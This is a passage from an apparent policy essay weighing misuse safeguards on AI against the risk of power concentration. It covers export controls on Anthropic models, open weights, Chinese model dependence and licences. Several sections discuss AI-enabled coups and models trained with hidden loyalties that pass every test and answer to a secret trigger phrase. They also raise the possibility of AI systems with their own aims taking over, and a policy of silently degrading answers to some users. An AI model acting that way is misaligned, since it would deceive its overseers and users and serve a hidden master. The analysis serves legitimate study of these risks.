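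National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* reports that a US official confirmed the order came from the Commerce Department, and calls it the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model. The reason for the order is less certain. Anthropic wrote that the letter cited national security without details, and that the company understood the concern to be a way to bypass Fable's safeguards. Gold (2026), in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*, reports that the government said a trusted partner had found such a method, and that CNN learned the partner was Amazon.

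Anthropic replied that the method revealed only a few minor software flaws, which other public models could find without any trick. Anthropic had an interest in minimising the problem, and the government hasn't published evidence that would settle how serious it was. On 26 June, the department let selected organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models.

Nothing public suggests that the government wanted to silence anyone, and Anthropic itself called the order a misunderstanding. But an outsider that evening could not have told a sincere safety measure from a pretext, because the models disappeared and the government gave no detailed explanation. If the department had wanted to punish Anthropic or deprive a foreign newspaper of the model before an election, it could have sent the same letter.

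Anthropic agrees that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent legal process based on technical facts. This would make it harder for the government to use safety as a pretext, while still letting it withdraw a model.

The company's own safeguards create another risk. It keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days so its staff can detect and study attempts to get past the safeguards. A government that could demand those records might learn a good deal about a journalist's sources. There is no evidence that this has happened, but the journalist would have no obvious way to find out if it had.

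### Preventing harm without a general power to refuse

Some ways of preventing harm don't give anyone the power that the argument describes. When a hospital fixes security flaws in its records software, an attacker's model becomes less useful, but nobody gains control over what people may ask a model. Better ventilation likewise reduces the harm an airborne virus can do without giving anyone that control. The argument can exclude these measures only by narrowing "prevent misuse" to mean stopping the attempt itself, even though patients are also protected when an attack is attempted and fails.

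Checks on physical materials can prevent some misuse while giving a government little power to suppress opposition. Howard suggests protecting chemical laboratories and the machines that print DNA, which he considers a much smaller and less invasive job than restricting the world's computers. A company that checks orders for DNA can refuse customers, and a government could use that power to cut off a university it disliked. The danger is limited because few forms of opposition need made-to-order DNA. However, hacking doesn't need it either, so this approach works only for some kinds of misuse.

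Leaving dangerous data out of training is harder to classify. It can't single out individual dissidents, because the developer makes one decision for every user. But it works well for removing an event from public memory, because users may mistake a political omission for an ordinary gap in the model's knowledge.

Howard would rather punish people who do harm than restrict the tools they use. Everyone could then keep the model, and nobody would have to approve each request. However, the police would still have to find the culprit, which takes some surveillance, and governments have long used prosecution against their opponents. A public trial at least makes the accusation visible and gives the accused a chance to answer it. Punishment prevents misuse only by deterring it, which wouldn't work on the people Bostrom fears most.

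The table compares six controls by how easily someone could turn them against opponents.

| Control | What it stops | Who can redirect it | Would outsiders notice? | Can someone undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data left out of training | Answers that need the missing knowledge | The developer before training, or a state that shapes the available text | Often not, since it looks like ignorance | Holders of the weights can retrain the model; users of a hosted model can't |
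| Trained refusals | Requests like those the developer taught the model to decline | The developer, or a state that sets its rules | Yes, if they test the right questions | The developer or anyone with the weights can retrain the model |
| Filters and hidden instructions | Chosen requests and answers on a hosted service | Whoever runs the service, very quickly | Refusals are easy to spot, slanted answers less so | The host can remove them at once |
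| Logs and account bans | Continued use by a chosen customer | The host, or a state that can demand the records | The customer notices a ban, but not someone reading her logs | The host can reopen an account, but can't take back information it has passed on |
| Withdrawal of a hosted model | All use of that model | The developer, or a state with authority over it | Immediately, though the reason may stay secret | The host can restore access |
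| Checks on DNA orders | Purchases of listed sequences | Suppliers, or whoever writes the list | Refused customers would | The supplier can accept the order later |

The tests that Ball and Hackemann propose would detect many political refusals. They wouldn't detect someone reading the logs, because that doesn't change the model's answers. Such monitoring may be more dangerous to a dissident than a refusal, since a recorded question could lead to her imprisonment.

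### How much the holder gets to decide

The second step of the argument, that whoever holds the power can use it against anything they call misuse, is truer of some controls than others. A DNA supplier can compare an order with a list of sequences from dangerous viruses, and outside scientists can check whether each sequence belongs on it. A filter for "extremism" depends on someone's judgement in every case. A provider can close an account for any reason or none, so it doesn't have to define misuse to ban someone.

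Controls also differ in how much they cost to redirect. Changing a hidden instruction costs almost nothing, but a filter trained to detect virology must be retrained to detect criticism of a president. Ball and Hackemann consider retraining moderately expensive and think that better pre-trained models are making it easier.

The third step can happen without bad faith, because a filter can obstruct a government's opponents even when everyone involved is trying only to prevent crime. The Chinese rules forbid content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system, so an official can sincerely regard a call for free elections as misuse. In computer security, the dissident's questions about spyware resemble a hacker's. Closed models blocked Hugging Face's defensive work in July, although nobody wanted to stop it.

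### Whether a holder would use the power

The four steps show only that someone could misuse a control. Whether anyone will depends on who holds it, what they want and what they expect to get away with. China's government has a motive to suppress opposition and the legal power to make companies help, and it has used that power. The appeals court and Judge Lin disagree about the Pentagon's motive. No public evidence shows that Anthropic or OpenAI has used its logs against critics, which is mildly reassuring, though such use would be hard to detect.

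A control can also outlast the people who introduced it. Suppose each new government has a 5% chance of turning a control against its opponents, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of ten successive governments does so is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. With a 1% chance each, it is about 10%. This is the same formula used earlier for people who hold a dangerous model. If the control expired after two governments, the figures would fall to about 10% and 2%.

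The chance that a government will abuse a control is unknown, and it depends partly on what earlier governments did. A government that abuses a control successfully may stay in power and do it again, while one disgraced for the abuse may make its successor more careful.

The control could be worth having even if there were a 40% chance that a government would abuse it. Suppose it lowers the chance of a catastrophic pandemic over the same period from 5% to 1%. If one abuse in twenty leads to a lasting dictatorship, the control raises the chance of dictatorship by 2 percentage points and lowers the chance of a pandemic by 4. If one abuse in four does, it raises the chance of dictatorship by 10 points. Nobody has good estimates of these numbers, and people will disagree about whether a lasting dictatorship is worse than a pandemic, but any decision about the control has to weigh both risks.

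### Police officers can refuse an order

An argument against every tool that a government could turn on its opponents would also rule out the police, who can arrest peaceful protesters as well as burglars. Most people still want a police force, and try to control it with courts, elections and a free press. They could reasonably treat controls on AI the same way.

Defenders of the argument can reply that a police force consists of people, some of whom may refuse to act. On 9 November 1989, Harald Jäger, the officer in charge at a Berlin Wall crossing, opened the gate to the crowd without an order from his superiors. A dictator who wants to silence thousands of critics usually needs many people to read their letters, arrest them and guard them, and any of these people may leak the plan or refuse to take part. But one engineer may be enough to change a chatbot's hidden instructions, and the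 change then applies to millions of conversations.

Autonomous weapons are an extreme case. The Pentagon's rules require "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but the Congressional Research Service explains that this doesn't mean a person must approve each attack. A commander can deploy a weapon that then selects its own targets. If such weapons replaced a thousand soldiers, the commander would no longer need the cooperation of a thousand people who could each refuse.

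The department isn't publicly known to use Claude in such weapons, and Amodei's stated objection was that today's models are too unreliable for them. More reliable models would remove that objection, but commanders could then rely on them for more tasks, which would make the loss of people who could refuse orders more serious.

People's refusal to help suppress opposition has been an unreliable protection against it. East Germany's secret police recruited tens of thousands of staff and many more informers, and most of them did what they were told. Automation makes suppression cheaper and reduces the number of accomplices needed, but governments have suppressed opposition without AI.

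If Anthropic trains Claude not to help with mass surveillance, every copy the government rents will refuse to do it, perhaps more consistently than human clerks would. The appeals court accepted this kind of built-in restriction as grounds for excluding the company. A government can also avoid these refusals by running an open-weight model and training it not to refuse.

### A narrower claim survives

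Some tools that prevent misuse can't be used to suppress opposition. Repairing software and improving ventilation, for example, prevent harm without giving anyone power over opponents. But anyone who can decide which uses of a general-purpose model to allow, and can enforce that decision against the user's will, can use the same power against people who challenge them. Most safeguards on a hosted model involve this kind of power. The danger applies to companies as well as governments, even if they start with good intentions.

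A safeguard against misuse is most dangerous to the opposition when one person can secretly redirect it and nobody can reverse the effects. Requiring police to get a judge's approval before reading a provider's logs gives dissidents some protection without giving criminals an unmonitored model. The requirement doesn't protect dissidents if the judge takes orders from the government, and in that case they have good reason to want their own copy of a model.

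## Would distributed control of AI models keep power from concentrating?

A dissident who has her own copy of a model can use it without a company's permission. Some supporters of open release also argue that if enough people have copies, no company or government will be able to use AI to dominate everyone else. Power is concentrated when a few people or institutions can impose their will and others can no longer resist or replace them. Spreading copies prevents this if the few owe their power to a model that nobody else has. But AI could also make a ruler hard to remove in ways that have little to do with who else can download the model.

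### How control of AI could become political power

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, ask how a small group, or even one person, could use AI to seize control of a country. They consider AI systems that surpass the best human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy and hacking. In Forethought's summary, *AI-enabled coups*, they say the most likely plotters are heads of state, military officials and leaders of frontier AI projects, and that a coup could happen even in an established democracy.

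Suppose a president loses an election and orders the army to close parliament. If enough generals, soldiers and officials refuse, the attempt fails. *AI-enabled coups* points out that even dictators rely on others in this way. But if the army consists mostly of AI-controlled drones, and AI systems do most of the ministries' work, the president needs only the few people who decide whom those systems obey.

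The same change could make his power last. Dictators have often fallen because workers went on strike or soldiers stopped defending them. If AI does most of a country's work, a strike does the ruler little harm, and he has less reason to keep the population content.

A group could also gain power by keeping the best models to itself. A company might use its unreleased models to speed up its research until it was far ahead of every rival. Davidson and colleagues treat concentration between AI projects separately from concentration within the leading ones. The difference matters for open release because a company can have ten competitors and still let only five of its staff use its newest model without restrictions.

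Hidden loyalties are harder to guard against. An engineer or chief executive could train a model to serve him secretly while behaving normally in every test. An army could buy the model, find nothing wrong and install it in its command systems, where it would obey the person who planted the loyalty when he needed it. If the developer used that model to help train its successor, the loyalty might carry over.

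In an interview with Wiblin (2025), *Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group to seize power*, Davidson described three ways to take power. Plotters could turn an existing army against the government, or a private group could build its own AI-controlled force. An elected leader could also use AI to gradually dismantle the checks on their power. The last of these probably needs the least advanced AI. A leader who wants to read officials' messages and replace the disloyal ones doesn't need a model better than every human expert, and an ordinary open-weight model might be enough.

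This argument is speculative, with no actual case to test it on, and several of its steps could fail. Generals may refuse to hand control of their weapons to software. A company that built a private army would need factories and a lot of electricity, which are hard to hide. Drones also need people to repair them, at least for now.

A reader commenting on *AI-enabled coups* raised another danger, which the plotters might overlook. They would have to trust their AI systems to seize power, and they couldn't easily use other people to keep those systems in check. If the systems had aims of their own, a human coup would make it easier for them to take over. This might deter a cautious plotter, but cautious people are less likely to attempt a coup in the first place.

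### Safeguards don't restrain the people in charge

Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, points out that preventing customers from misusing a model doesn't stop the people who control it from doing so. A chief executive who wants help with a coup can have the filters switched off, and a government can take over the model. Better security against theft doesn't stop them either, because they have permission to use the weights. Shlegeris worries that developers who have trained a model to refuse terrorists will think they have dealt with misuse in general.

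Trained refusals may still help a little. If a company's staff normally use a version of the model that won't plan a coup, a chief executive who wants a more obedient version has to ask somebody for it. The company can require several people to approve such requests, which makes a secret plot harder. But a president who can openly change the rules doesn't need to plot in secret, and one who only wants to watch more dissidents may never ask for anything the model would refuse.

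### The case for spreading control

If nobody can be trusted to hold the control points, one answer is to have fewer of them. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Konwinski accepts that advanced AI could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. But he thinks a handful of companies are starting to decide, in the name of safety, who may work on the best systems. He co-founded Databricks, which sells access to open-weight models, so he has a commercial interest in the question too.

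Konwinski's main example is an Anthropic policy that could silently worsen a model's answers when someone appeared to be using it to train a competing system. Researchers complained, and Anthropic reversed the policy. Konwinski objects less to the policy than to the company's assumption that it was entitled to set it. The case also bears on hidden loyalties, because a company that can secretly make its model serve some customers worse could do the same for political reasons.

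Konwinski compares AI with the early internet, which could have ended up in the hands of a few telephone and computer companies. Vint Cerf helped develop protocols that any network could use, and Tim Berners-Lee designed the web so that anyone could build on it. The comparison only partly supports Konwinski's argument. A new website costs very little, while he estimates that training a new frontier model costs billions of dollars. Open protocols also didn't stop Google from dominating search or Facebook from dominating social networks. Both companies used the open internet to reach their customers but didn't share what made them powerful, such as their data and computers.

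The argument for independence from suppliers became more concrete in June 2026, when Anthropic shut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to comply with an American export-control order. Z.AI released GLM-5.2 the next day, and its founder used the occasion to lament the sudden restriction of frontier models, according to R Street Institute's *Model Panic*. *Who controls intelligence?* (2026), an opinion article in the Turkish newspaper Daily Sabah, argues that hospitals and armies can't rely solely on a service that another country can cut off overnight. *Don’t close the doors on open-weight AI*, an editorial in the Indian newspaper Hindustan Times, makes the same point about countries that rent AI from a "foreign gatekeeper". Policy writers call this independence AI sovereignty, as in the subtitle of *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* from CNAS, a Washington think tank.

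There is a strong case that open-weight models give users more independence. A hospital in Ankara that runs GLM-5.2 on its own servers can keep using it whatever the US or Chinese government decides. But according to the Daily Sabah article, running a model on your own servers isn't automatically secure, since the hospital needs hardware and staff who can maintain and protect the system.

### Dissidents

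In *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom*, Gladstein (2026) argues that these models matter to political activists. He works with the Human Rights Foundation, which has trained dozens of activists to use AI, including Srdja Popović from Serbia and Leopoldo López from Venezuela. Activists have used AI to build online museums for political prisoners, apps for the families of jailed dissidents and ways to communicate when the internet goes down.

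Gladstein objects that companies running closed models can read what their users write. A government can then ask for the records, or a spy can steal them. Closed services also generally require a card from a trusted bank, which billions of people don't have. He concludes that open weights are the only way a dissident can use AI without leaking information to the regime.

This argument is too optimistic. A government that has put spyware on a dissident's laptop can read her screen whichever model she uses. The models she can run herself may also not be good enough. Gladstein concedes that local AI is "still in the early stages" and that phone-sized models can't run the personal assistants that activists need. To use a larger model, she would usually have to rent a computer from someone, who may keep records. His examples are therefore better evidence that AI is useful to activists than that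 public weights are.

Even so, public weights let her choose a host in a country whose police don't cooperate with her own, and move if that changes.

### Competition and outside scrutiny

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, any company with servers can sell access to it. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* explains that competition between these hosts pushes the price towards the cost of computing. A developer with the only good model could charge much more, or refuse to sell to a competitor. Public weights remove most of this power, at least over customers for whom the open model is good enough.

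Public weights also let outsiders examine a model without asking permission. They can test it as often as they like, and the developer can't quietly change it during testing. The Manhattan Institute cites independent tests in which several Chinese models wrote less secure code depending on who the user was. The difference could come from deliberate training or from something the models picked up from their data, and the tests alone don't establish which. But they do show that outsiders can detect a model treating users differently.

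Outside researchers can find out whether a model's code quality depends on the user's identity by varying that identity and comparing the results. A carefully hidden loyalty would be much harder to find. If it is triggered only by a phrase that one person knows, a researcher could ask the model millions of questions without finding it. With the weights, she could also examine the model's internal workings, but she still wouldn't know what to look for. Outsiders can examine only the models that developers publish, and the version that matters may be the one that a company's chief executive uses in private.

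### What it takes to run a copy

Konwinski and Gladstein both want ordinary researchers and citizens to be able to use capable AI. The weights are only part of what this requires. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, and if each takes up 4 bits, the total is:

*2.8 trillion × 4 bits ÷ 8 bits per byte = 1.4 trillion bytes, or 1.4 terabytes*

This is a small amount of disk space, but the machine has to keep all the weights in fast memory to run the model at a useful speed, because K3 uses a different small share of them for each fragment of text. An accelerator (a chip designed for AI) such as NVIDIA's H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory, so the 1,400 gigabytes of weights fill ten accelerators. That leaves 10 gigabytes in total for the text that users are working on. The actual download is larger, at 1.56 terabytes, and would need twelve.

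A laptop with 32 gigabytes of memory could hold at most 64 billion weights at 4 bits each, about 1/44 of K3's total, and only if the weights used all of the memory. A newspaper or a university could probably afford ten accelerators, but most individuals couldn't, and in some countries they would also have to justify the purchase to the police.

The larger problem is that having the same model doesn't give people the same power. If an opposition group owns ten accelerators and the government owns 100,000, the group can run one copy of K3 and the government can run 10,000. If each copy can read a thousand documents an hour, the group can read a thousand an hour and the government can read ten million.

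For some tasks, such as translating a leaked contract, explaining a tax law or checking a phone for spyware, 10,000 copies of a model wouldn't do much better than one. But a government that wants to read everyone's messages, run ministries without officials or control an army of drones needs a great many copies, and so does a company that wants AI to do its research. Davidson and colleagues worry most about these uses, and public weights do the least to make people equal in them.

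Public weights may even shift power towards the owners of chips. When the best models are free, developers earn less from them, and the companies that sell computing power earn more. The Hindustan Times editorial notes that Nvidia gains from having many small builders, because they need chips everywhere.

### A lead of a few months

Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by several months. A shorter lag makes exclusive access harder to maintain, which helps to divide power but also makes misuse harder to prevent. In the foreword to a November 2026 report, the chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party cite an American developer's finding that the newest model from Zhipu (also known as Z.AI) could build complete attacks on software about as well as Mythos Preview. Five months earlier, Mythos Preview had been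 considered too dangerous for general release.

At the current pace, a lead of five months is probably too short for a company to take over a country. But the lead would matter more if AI systems sped up AI research. If progress were four times as fast, a five-month lead would equal twenty months at today's pace. The company's rivals might speed up too, but only if they had comparable models and enough computers to run them. The five-month figure also covers only models that outsiders can test, not those a developer is using internally and hasn't announced.

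### A few developers who could stop

Hedlin (2026) points out in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese, naming GLM 5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8. Millions of people can hold copies, but the next generation of models depends on a few companies that all answer to the same government.

China's government hasn't settled on a policy on open models. On 17 July 2026, the day after Moonshot released K3, President Xi Jinping urged an audience in Shanghai to encourage open source, according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026). Nine days before the speech, Reuters had reported that the Commerce Ministry had called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI to discuss limiting foreign access to their best models. The Wire China reports that the options went as far as banning public release.

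In October, the ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reports that they would cover the core technology of models that were trained on "important data" and either have at least 2 trillion weights or rank among the world's top ten. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) also reports a threshold of 10^26 operations for the computing used in training. K3 meets the threshold of 2 trillion weights.

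The draft exempts open-source technology that is already public, and the government promised simpler procedures, such as automatic licences, for other exports of open-source AI. This doesn't amount to a ban on open weights, but a company would need the state's permission to publish new ones, and the state could withhold it. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that companies have had to register certain exports of the listed technologies since 16 October, even though the rules aren't final. This interim requirement evidently didn't stop Moonshot from making the weights of K3.1 Pro, a model the same size as K3, available by 5 November.

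The American supply of open models isn't secure either. The Manhattan Institute describes American open releases as voluntary and one-off, so developers can't plan around the next one. Gladstein reports that people in the industry feared for open weights when Jensen Huang resigned as head of Nvidia, and were relieved when he returned. If one executive's departure can cause that much worry, control over the supply of new models is much less distributed than control over copies of existing ones.

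If developers stop releasing open models, people who already have copies can keep using and fine-tuning them. A hospital may be able to summarise patient records with an ageing model for years, but an opposition that hopes to keep up with a government's newest systems will soon need a better one.

### American companies that depend on Chinese models

The two House committees published their report, *Beijing's AI Playbook*, on 20 November 2026 after a seven-month investigation. They found that Chinese open-weight models are already widely used across the American economy and that much of this use is hard to track. They attributed this adoption to low prices, the freedom to customise the models and the lack of an American alternative that is as good for the money.

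Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) reports that the committees studied three companies as "illustrative, not exhaustive" examples. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that one powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. Another summarises about 250,000 customer support cases and calls a day. DoorDash, the food delivery company, had approved and deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost at least $5,000 to run. Neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer. Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor, built its own model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5.

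Uren (2026) reports in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* that 60% of the tokens American customers requested through the OpenRouter marketplace in August went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. This figure may understate the use of open-weight models because it leaves out companies that run models on their own machines. But it may overstate their use across American business, because people who use a marketplace tend to shop around. It also measures tokens rather than spending. American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token, so they could still account for most of the spending with a small share of the tokens.

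The committees' chairmen compare the models with telephone equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. Small American carriers bought it because it was cheap, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. The comparison fits badly in one way, because telephone equipment needs spare parts and updates from its maker, whereas Airbnb's copies of Qwen would keep working if Alibaba went out of business. The committees accept that running the models on American servers greatly reduces the risk of sending customers' data to China.

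In another way, the models could be worse than the equipment, because a company may not know that it is using one. Someone can download a model, alter it, rename it and build it into another product without disclosing its origin. Replacing a model also takes time. DoorDash estimated six months for one that was part of a larger system.

The committees also think China wants this dependence. They cite researchers at a Chinese state academy who described the country's approach as combining cheap exports with a "high-stickiness" network of products that customers would find hard to leave. They add that leading Chinese developers are losing a lot of money and rely on state support. Low prices may therefore not last, and new licences already require some large commercial users to negotiate separate terms. But a developer can raise the price only of its next model, so a company with a good enough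 copy under the old licence can wait for a better offer.

Uren finds the report vague about security. The committees warn that ordinary tests may miss problems in Chinese models, but Uren thinks the same is probably true of any AI system. DoorDash told the committees that it treats a model's outputs as untrusted and runs several overlapping checks. Uren worries more that American developers will fail to compete at all.

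In response, the committees want to ban Chinese models from federal systems and remove them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, according to Yeni Safak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. Reuters' *SpaceX's Cursor weighs phasing out Chinese AI models over geopolitical risk* reports that the Trump administration is considering the milder step of making American companies disclose their use of Chinese models. Cursor told the committees it might stop using Chinese models because of geopolitical risk. Its new owner, SpaceX, also has a commercial reason to drop them, because it makes the competing Grok models.

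These findings both support and weaken the case for distributed control. The three companies have more freedom than they would as customers of one closed developer, but they got it by building on models from a country whose government controls what its developers may publish.

### What open models can and can't counter

Governments can download models too. China's government hardly needs to download Chinese models, because it can get them directly from the companies. Published weights most help an autocrat who has money and computers but no AI industry. He gets a capable model without building one, and no foreign company can refuse him service. Gladstein writes that authoritarian states are already using AI for surveillance and censorship on an unprecedented scale, and argues that activists need AI to fight back. They do, but when both sides have equal access to a model, the side with more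 computers, police and data can do more with it.

| Form of concentration | What public weights change | What they don't change |
|---|---|---|
| Market for models | Many hosts can sell the same model, so its developer can't set the price alone | A few companies still make the chips and own the largest data centres |
| Information | People can consult a model that no provider can watch or alter | The developer's slant stays in the model until someone finds and removes it |
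| Computing power | Very little | Whoever owns more machines can run more copies and train the next model |
| Government | Critics get better tools for research and organising | Rulers can still replace officials who might have refused an order |
| Military force | Very little | An army that no longer needs soldiers' consent can ignore critics, however well informed |

The effects of open models on markets and information matter, because a government finds it harder to seize the army if newspapers can expose the plan and businesses don't depend on its favour. Open models could therefore help to prevent a coup in its early stages, especially a slow one carried out by an elected leader. They would do much less once a ruler had an obedient automated army.

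Anthropic's Dario Amodei fears that authoritarian states will build stronger models than the United States and use them for surveillance or to gain military superiority. He wants tighter controls on chip exports to China, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Amodei doubles down on open-weight risk stance*. Export controls at least address computing power, which open release doesn't. But The Decoder also reports critics' familiar counterargument that cutting off sales mainly helps China's own chip industry grow. The Hindustan Times editorial objects that Amodei's remedies favour those who already have the computers. Export controls could keep one government from becoming dominant while making it easier for another to do so.

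### Antitrust, public computing and competing closed developers

Antitrust law can stop a company from buying its competitors or using one monopoly to build another. It could matter for open models too, since Nvidia, the leading seller of AI chips, has acquired Hugging Face, where many people download them. But competition cases are slow. The US government sued Google over its search monopoly in 2020 and didn't win a ruling until 2024, and frontier models change completely in less time than that. Antitrust law also doesn't restrain the government that enforces it.

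The Manhattan Institute proposes using an antitrust exemption to get American developers to publish open-weight models. The leading developers have asked Congress for this exemption, a safe harbour that would let them cooperate against security threats and distillation without breaking competition law. A developer that used it would have to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once each had passed an independent risk evaluation. This would make the supply of open models steadier and less dependent on Chinese developers. However, a developer could give up the exemption if publishing became too costly. The models would also have to be good enough to compete with Chinese ones, safe enough to publish and no threat to the developers' own products, and the Manhattan Institute admits that the range of such models is narrow.

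Public computing addresses the shortage of computing power that remains even when model weights are open. Konwinski proposes a research commons, paid for by governments, philanthropists and companies, where scientists could use frontier-scale computers without joining a private laboratory. The House committees recommend a national initiative that would include public computing, shared testing facilities and government contracts for American open-weight models. It would also give developers lawful access to the outputs of closed American models for training. Uren jokes that this would alarm lobbyists at OpenAI and Anthropic, because others would be allowed to distil their models.

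Konwinski concedes that even a well-funded commons couldn't match the budgets of the largest companies, but he hopes scarcity would push its researchers towards ideas the companies overlook. Whoever pays for the computers can also switch them off, which weakens a commons as a check on power. A university that criticised the government could lose access to the commons as easily as to a closed model. Several countries or independent foundations could share ownership so that none of them could cut off access alone.

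The third alternative is to keep the best models closed but make sure several independent companies have them. This preserves the safeguards against ordinary criminals while denying any one company a monopoly. How well it protects against hidden loyalties depends on how the buyer uses the models. Suppose an army buys from three developers, and each model has an independent 5% chance of containing a hidden loyalty. The chance that all three do is 0.05^3, or one in 8,000. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95^3, or about 14%.

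Suppose, for illustration, that an army buys AI models from three suppliers and each model has an independent 5% chance of containing a hidden loyalty. If the army divides its forces so that any two systems can stop the third, a plotter needs at least two of the models, and the chance that two or more contain a hidden loyalty is about 0.7%. If any one system can do irreparable damage alone, using three suppliers instead of one nearly triples the risk. The loyalties might not be independent, since companies hire one another's staff and train on similar data. The same reasoning applies to open-weight models, where an army might believe it had three suppliers when all three had built on the same Chinese base model.

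Competition between closed developers also works only if they don't all give in to the same government. When Anthropic refused to allow some uses of Claude, the Pentagon already had contracts with three of its competitors. An army with several suppliers still has one commander, who would have more companies to ask if he were planning a coup. Davidson and colleagues' concern about loyalty to institutional leaders would remain unless all the suppliers had built their systems to refuse unlawful orders and he had no way to replace them.

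## Can community norms and accountability replace central control?

Once people in many countries hold copies of a model, no company or government can stop all of them from misusing it. Some supporters of open release would try to restrain the people who have copies instead of controlling the copies. Developers would agree on what not to publish, licences would forbid harmful uses, model-sharing sites would expel people who broke the rules, and courts would hold wrongdoers liable. Users would not need approval in advance, so no single office could use the system against its critics.

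Proposals for community governance of AI come from very different sources. Concordia AI and Z.AI report in their *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that a Chinese national standards committee wants model providers and open-source communities to write shared rules and tell users which uses they prohibit. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel, in *Avoiding AGI Catastrophe, Part 1*, wants a worldwide network of computers to run advanced AI under "a constitutional collective, not a plutocracy and not a sovereign". Alexander Long (2024) proposes in *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* that many people train and own a model together, with changes "subject to community oversight".

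However, neither Goertzel nor Long wants people to download the finished model. Goertzel rejects "an uncoordinated swarm of black-box open weights", and Long's design requires that nobody can extract a working copy from the network. They concede a good deal to critics of open release, because their positions suggest that a community can't govern people who have private copies.

The instruments differ in who uses them and what they need to know.

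| Instrument | Who acts, and against whom | Evidence needed | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release norms | Developers, against a developer that publishes recklessly | Test results | Criticism, lost customers and partners |
| Use-restricting licences | The developer, against a user | Proof of a forbidden use | Loss of the licence, a lawsuit |
| Site moderation | The site, against people who upload models | The files, their descriptions, complaints | Warning label, removal, ban |
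| Incident reports | Anyone who notices misuse, against nobody directly | Logs or traces of an attack | None, unless somebody acts on the report |
| Votes and deposits in a network | Members, against other members | Repeated calculations, voting records | Loss of money, reputation or access |
| Liability | Victims or prosecutors, against users, developers or distributors | Proof of who caused the harm | Damages, fines, prison |

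### Agreements among developers

Concordia AI and Z.AI suggest that developers sort their models into green, yellow and red zones. A developer would publish a green model, release a yellow one in stages or only to approved users, and suspend the release of a red one. Each developer would judge its own models. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI also asks for safety measures before release. Özcan and colleagues note that the code is voluntary and that the French developer Mistral has reportedly committed to it.

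Developers sometimes restrain themselves, as Z.AI did with its staged release of GLM-5.3 and Moonshot did by limiting K3.1 Pro's training on hacking. But these cases don't show how often this happens, because the public doesn't find out when a company quietly decides not to publish a model.

Suppose that ten developers can each build a dangerous model, and each independently holds back with a probability of 90%. The chance that all ten hold back is:

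*0.9^10 ≈ 0.35, or 35%*

If ten developers each independently hold back a model 90% of the time, the chance that all ten do so is about 35%. To raise that chance to 90%, each would have to hold back about 99% of the time. The chance is higher if the developers respond to the same evidence, and it would be 90% if all ten always made the same decision. A norm of sharing test results might therefore help even if it made no single developer more cautious. But once one developer has published, the others lose most of their reason to wait. Even so, an agreement that eventually fails can give hospitals more time to repair their software.

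Developers can enforce such an agreement mainly through reputation. A company that sells to banks has reason to care what other developers and security researchers think of it, but some people want notoriety. *How to Regulate Unsecured "Open-Source" AI* (Harris, 2023) reports that the creator of GPT-4Chan, a model trained to produce hate speech, advertised it as "The most horrible model on the internet".

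### Restrictions that disappear from licences

A developer can publish a model under a licence that forbids uses such as surveillance. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) found that licences with acceptable-use policies were gaining a larger share of downloads, mostly from licences without them. But *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use* (2025) examined 1.7 million model pages and found that fewer than 650,000 had a licence at all. Alibaba's Qwen and several other prominent model families used licences that did not restrict what the models could be used for.

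A developer's licence restrictions often don't reach the people who end up using the model. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) found that as people adapted models, they tended to replace restrictive licences with more permissive ones. Google's Gemma licence was among those replaced, even though it requires anyone who passes on the model to include a copy of the terms.

More terms disappear when programmers build a model into an application. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared the licences of models with those of the applications that used them. In 35.5% of cases, the application had a permissive licence that dropped the model's restrictions. Their later study, *Don't Trust the Label* (2026), examined licences written for AI, which often prohibit particular uses. Applications kept these licences in only 4.2% of cases. Of 321 applications that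 used the programming model StarCoder and declared a licence, 314 had dropped StarCoder's terms.

These figures measure how often labels are missing, not how often people use models in forbidden ways. The programmer who dropped StarCoder's terms may never have used the model for surveillance, but the next person to use the application can't easily learn that the model's developer prohibited it. The 2026 study also covers only models whose developers declare their training data, about 7% of those on Hugging Face, and these may not be typical.

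Copyleft licences, which require people to share their modifications on the same terms, survived the same step 39% of the time. Jewitt and colleagues point out that programmers have had software for checking copyleft terms for decades but have nothing comparable for restrictions on how people use a model. Better tools could help, and a prototype from the team's 2025 study could resolve 86.4% of the licence conflicts in applications.

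Such a tool would mostly help people who want to comply. To enforce a licence against anyone else, the developer has to discover the forbidden use and sue. Harris considers licences meaningless against spies and scammers, who are already breaking the law.

### What model-sharing sites can remove

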